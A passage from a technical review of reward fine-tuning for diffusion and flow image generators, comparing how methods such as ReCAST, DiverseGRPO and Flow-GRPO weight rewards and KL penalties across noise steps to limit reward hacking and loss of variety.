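$$\Delta D_t = \ln\frac{\bar r_{t-1}}{\bar r_t}$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the average reward after finishing from level $t$. A little noise leaves most of the strong generator's image intact, so the score stays high. Heavy noise erases the image, and the score drops to what Stable Diffusion would have achieved by itself. The gain is largest where the score drops most steeply. If finishing from one level gives an average of 0.8 and finishing from the next noisier level gives 0.6, the gain is $\ln(0.8/0.6) \approx 0.29$.

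### Do the weights fit what the rewards score?

The gains for composition rewards, such as GenEval and text rendering, are concentrated towards the noisy end of the chain, as expected for rewards that check which objects or words an image contains. Appearance rewards fit the expected pattern much less well. The gains for PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore and the aesthetic score are close to uniform along the chain, rather than concentrated at the low-noise end.

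On a chain of 25 steps, where step 25 is pure noise, the gain peaked at nearby steps, 17 for text rendering and CLIPScore and 15 for HPSv2 and PickScore. If the chain uses the common shift of 3, those steps have noise levels of about 0.86 and 0.82. ImageReward, which imitates human preference, peaked sharply towards the noisy end along with the composition rewards. Using a second strong generator, Nano Banana Pro, moved the peaks by at most two steps, so they don't seem to depend much on the generator.

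The aesthetic score is the most awkward case. *ReCAST* starts from the intuition that an aesthetic reward gives little information until the image is nearly clean. Its measure for this score matches that intuition, peaking at the clean end, when the order of the divergence, an adjustable parameter, is 0.75 or below. At orders of 1.5 and above, including the order of 2 used in training, the measure peaks near the noisy end.

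Appearance rewards still end up with more weight at low noise, largely because of the second constraint. Take an invented case with two rewards, two steps and equal budgets. The appearance reward has a normalized gain of 1 at both steps, while the composition reward has 1.6 at the high-noise step and 0.4 at the low-noise step. Applying *ReCAST*'s procedure gives these weights:

| | High-noise step | Low-noise step |
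|---|---|---|
| Composition reward | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Appearance reward | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The appearance reward is equally informative at both steps, but it gets nearly twice as much weight at low noise because the composition reward takes up the high-noise step.

The gains also come from comparisons with a generator that really is better, so they show where the difference between good and mediocre images arises. Hacking produces images that the proxy overrates, and different steps might create those. To find them, one could add noise to images from a hacked model instead of the strong generator, then find the noise level at which the original model stops reproducing the inflated score. *ReCAST* does not report this measurement, so the idea that each reward is exploited at the steps that control what it scores remains untested.

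### ReCAST on rewards it did not train on

The training results are more encouraging. *ReCAST* first fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 120 steps on CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore. It then adds either text rendering or GenEval for 60 more steps and compares its schedule against constant weights. Five budgets and three random seeds give 15 matched pairs in each setting. The table shows the averages, with the weighted sum of the training rewards in the top row.

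| Score | Text rendering: original | Constant weights | ReCAST | GenEval: original | Constant weights | ReCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | 1.642 | 2.867 | 2.920 | 1.784 | 2.881 | 2.878 |
| ImageReward | 1.140 | 1.422 | 1.482 | 1.024 | 1.198 | 1.289 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.388 | 5.486 | 5.578 | 5.949 | 5.864 | 5.968 |
| HPSv3 | 12.69 | 12.74 | 13.14 | 9.19 | 8.02 | 8.58 |
| UnifiedReward-2 | 3.015 | 3.154 | 3.176 | 2.682 | 2.671 | 2.705 |

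In the text-rendering setting, every held-out score rose above the original model's under both schedules, so there was little measurable hacking to prevent. The GenEval setting is a better test because constant weights pushed three held-out scores below the original model's, although both schedules reached the same training reward. ReCAST recovered about half of the drop on HPSv3 and all of it on the other two scores.

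The GenEval evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. ReCAST won 9 or 10 of the 15 pairs on each held-out score, and chance alone would produce 10 or more wins about 15% of the time. Much of the ImageReward advantage comes from one budget, which gave HPSv2 double weight. Results with constant weights varied widely between seeds at that budget, and leaving it out shrinks the advantage from 0.09 to 0.02. The HPSv3 advantage shrinks proportionally less, from 0.56 to about 0.40. There were no human ratings or measures of variety. In the text-rendering setting, a language model that compared pairs of images chose ReCAST's image 57% of the time.

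An ablation on the text-rendering task removed the requirement that every step get the same total weight. The schedule still produced about two thirds of the gain over constant weights (0.068 of 0.099). These gains are in the training rewards and come from a single seed, so the ablation doesn't show whether equal weight per step reduces hacking.

### The same penalty at high and low noise

KL penalties have the imbalance noted earlier: under Flow-GRPO they weigh most heavily on the low-noise steps. Their purpose is to limit changes to the distribution of finished images. That distribution is hard to compute, as *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) explains, so in practice developers penalize each step separately and add up the results. For flow models, the sum is

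$$\sum_t \frac{\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t} \;=\; \sum_t \omega_t\, \lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2, \qquad \omega_t = \frac{\beta^2\,\Delta t}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

where $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's velocity and $\beta$ is the factor from the sampler that multiplies the velocity. Under Flow-GRPO's noise formula, with equal step lengths, $\omega_t$ is proportional to $(1-t)/t$.

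The table shows how far the model can move at different steps for the same penalty. All values are relative to $t = 0.5$. The last column follows from $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta$, where a change in velocity moves the predicted clean image by $t$ times as much.

| Noise level $t$ | Penalty for the same velocity change | Velocity change for the same penalty | Resulting shift in the predicted clean image |
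|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

For the same penalty, the model can move its predicted clean image 81 times as far at $t = 0.9$ as at $t = 0.1$. Real step lengths increase this imbalance. In the ten-step chain with a shift of 3, the same velocity change is penalized about 490 times as heavily at the last step as at the second.

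The imbalance comes from Flow-GRPO's choice of noise, and other choices would reduce it. DanceGRPO's default constant noise makes the penalty at $t = 0.1$ only about twice as heavy as at $t = 0.9$, again assuming equal step lengths. Developers can also set the weights by hand. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) defines its penalty as a weighted sum of squared velocity differences and reports that the divergence from the original model stayed low and stable during training. This shows that the penalty restrained the model, but not which weights best prevent hacking.

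### Stronger penalties where layout forms

In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues object to the KL penalty because of this imbalance. They argue that the first steps hold a limited "diversity budget", which the penalty protects least because the sampler's noise is strongest there. In later steps, the noise is so small that the penalty blocks useful refinement of detail. They replace the penalty with a structure-aware Wasserstein distance that strongly constrains the first steps, and remove the constraint after a chosen cutoff.

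The change of distance matters as much as the cutoff. The squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with the same spread is $\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$, with no division by the noise. With equal step lengths, the same change in velocity is then penalised about equally at every step, and the developer can add a weight to protect particular steps.

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) argues that per-step penalties control the finished images only indirectly, because they penalize any change in the sampling process, even one that leaves the distribution of images unchanged. For example, if the original model turns half of its starting noises into red cars and half into blue ones, and fine-tuning swaps the two halves, the images are as varied as before but the penalty is large. Hand-chosen step weights weaken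 the link between the penalty and the images further, because the KL terms add up to the divergence between the two sampling processes only when they are weighted equally.

The proposed remedy keeps a penalty on the velocity for stability and adds a term that depends only on the finished images. That term can measure, for example, the distance between the generated images and a reference set, or the variety among the generated images. Each image receives a bonus or deduction based on how it changes the measure, and any policy-gradient method can treat this bonus or deduction as an ordinary reward. This avoids deciding in advance which steps need protection, although the signal still has to pass through the steps during training.

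### Which end needs restraint?

The methods lead to conflicting recommendations:

| Method | High-noise steps | Low-noise steps | What the comparison measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaScope | Skips about the first 10% | Skips about the last 36% | Variety and held-out scores at equal proxy reward |
| B2-DiffuRL | Trains them last | Trains them throughout | Variety, at a higher proxy reward than DDPO |
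| Selective timestep weighting | Trains them hardest | Trains them least | Speed, and match to the prompt |
| ReCAST | Favours composition rewards | Favours appearance rewards | Held-out scores at similar proxy reward |

The evidence favors limiting training at high-noise steps when the problem is lost variety. HRF leaves out the noisiest steps, AdaScope skips a few of them and B2-DiffuRL postpones them, and all three kept more variety than DDPO under most rewards. AdaScope and B2-DiffuRL did so without losing proxy reward. This is compatible with high-noise training raising the reward fastest, because a step with a large effect on the finished image can quickly raise the score and also narrow the range of images.

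There is some evidence that limiting updates at low-noise steps helps when the fault is in colour or texture. Shen and colleagues saw oversaturated images when they removed the discount on low-noise steps in Direct-Align, and SGPO pulls the model towards the original in the last stage. AdaScope skips the last 18 steps, which are also low-noise, but no experiment shows what skipping them contributes. GRPO-Guard's gradient balancing also reduces the relative weight of low-noise updates, though its correction to clipping seemed to matter more.

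A stronger penalty at high noise could also block layout changes that people want, such as the corrected cup and umbrella in Zhang and Liu's example. *ReCAST* gives composition rewards the most weight at the noisy steps, where *DiverseGRPO* applies its constraint. The same penalty would probably do little harm with an aesthetic reward.
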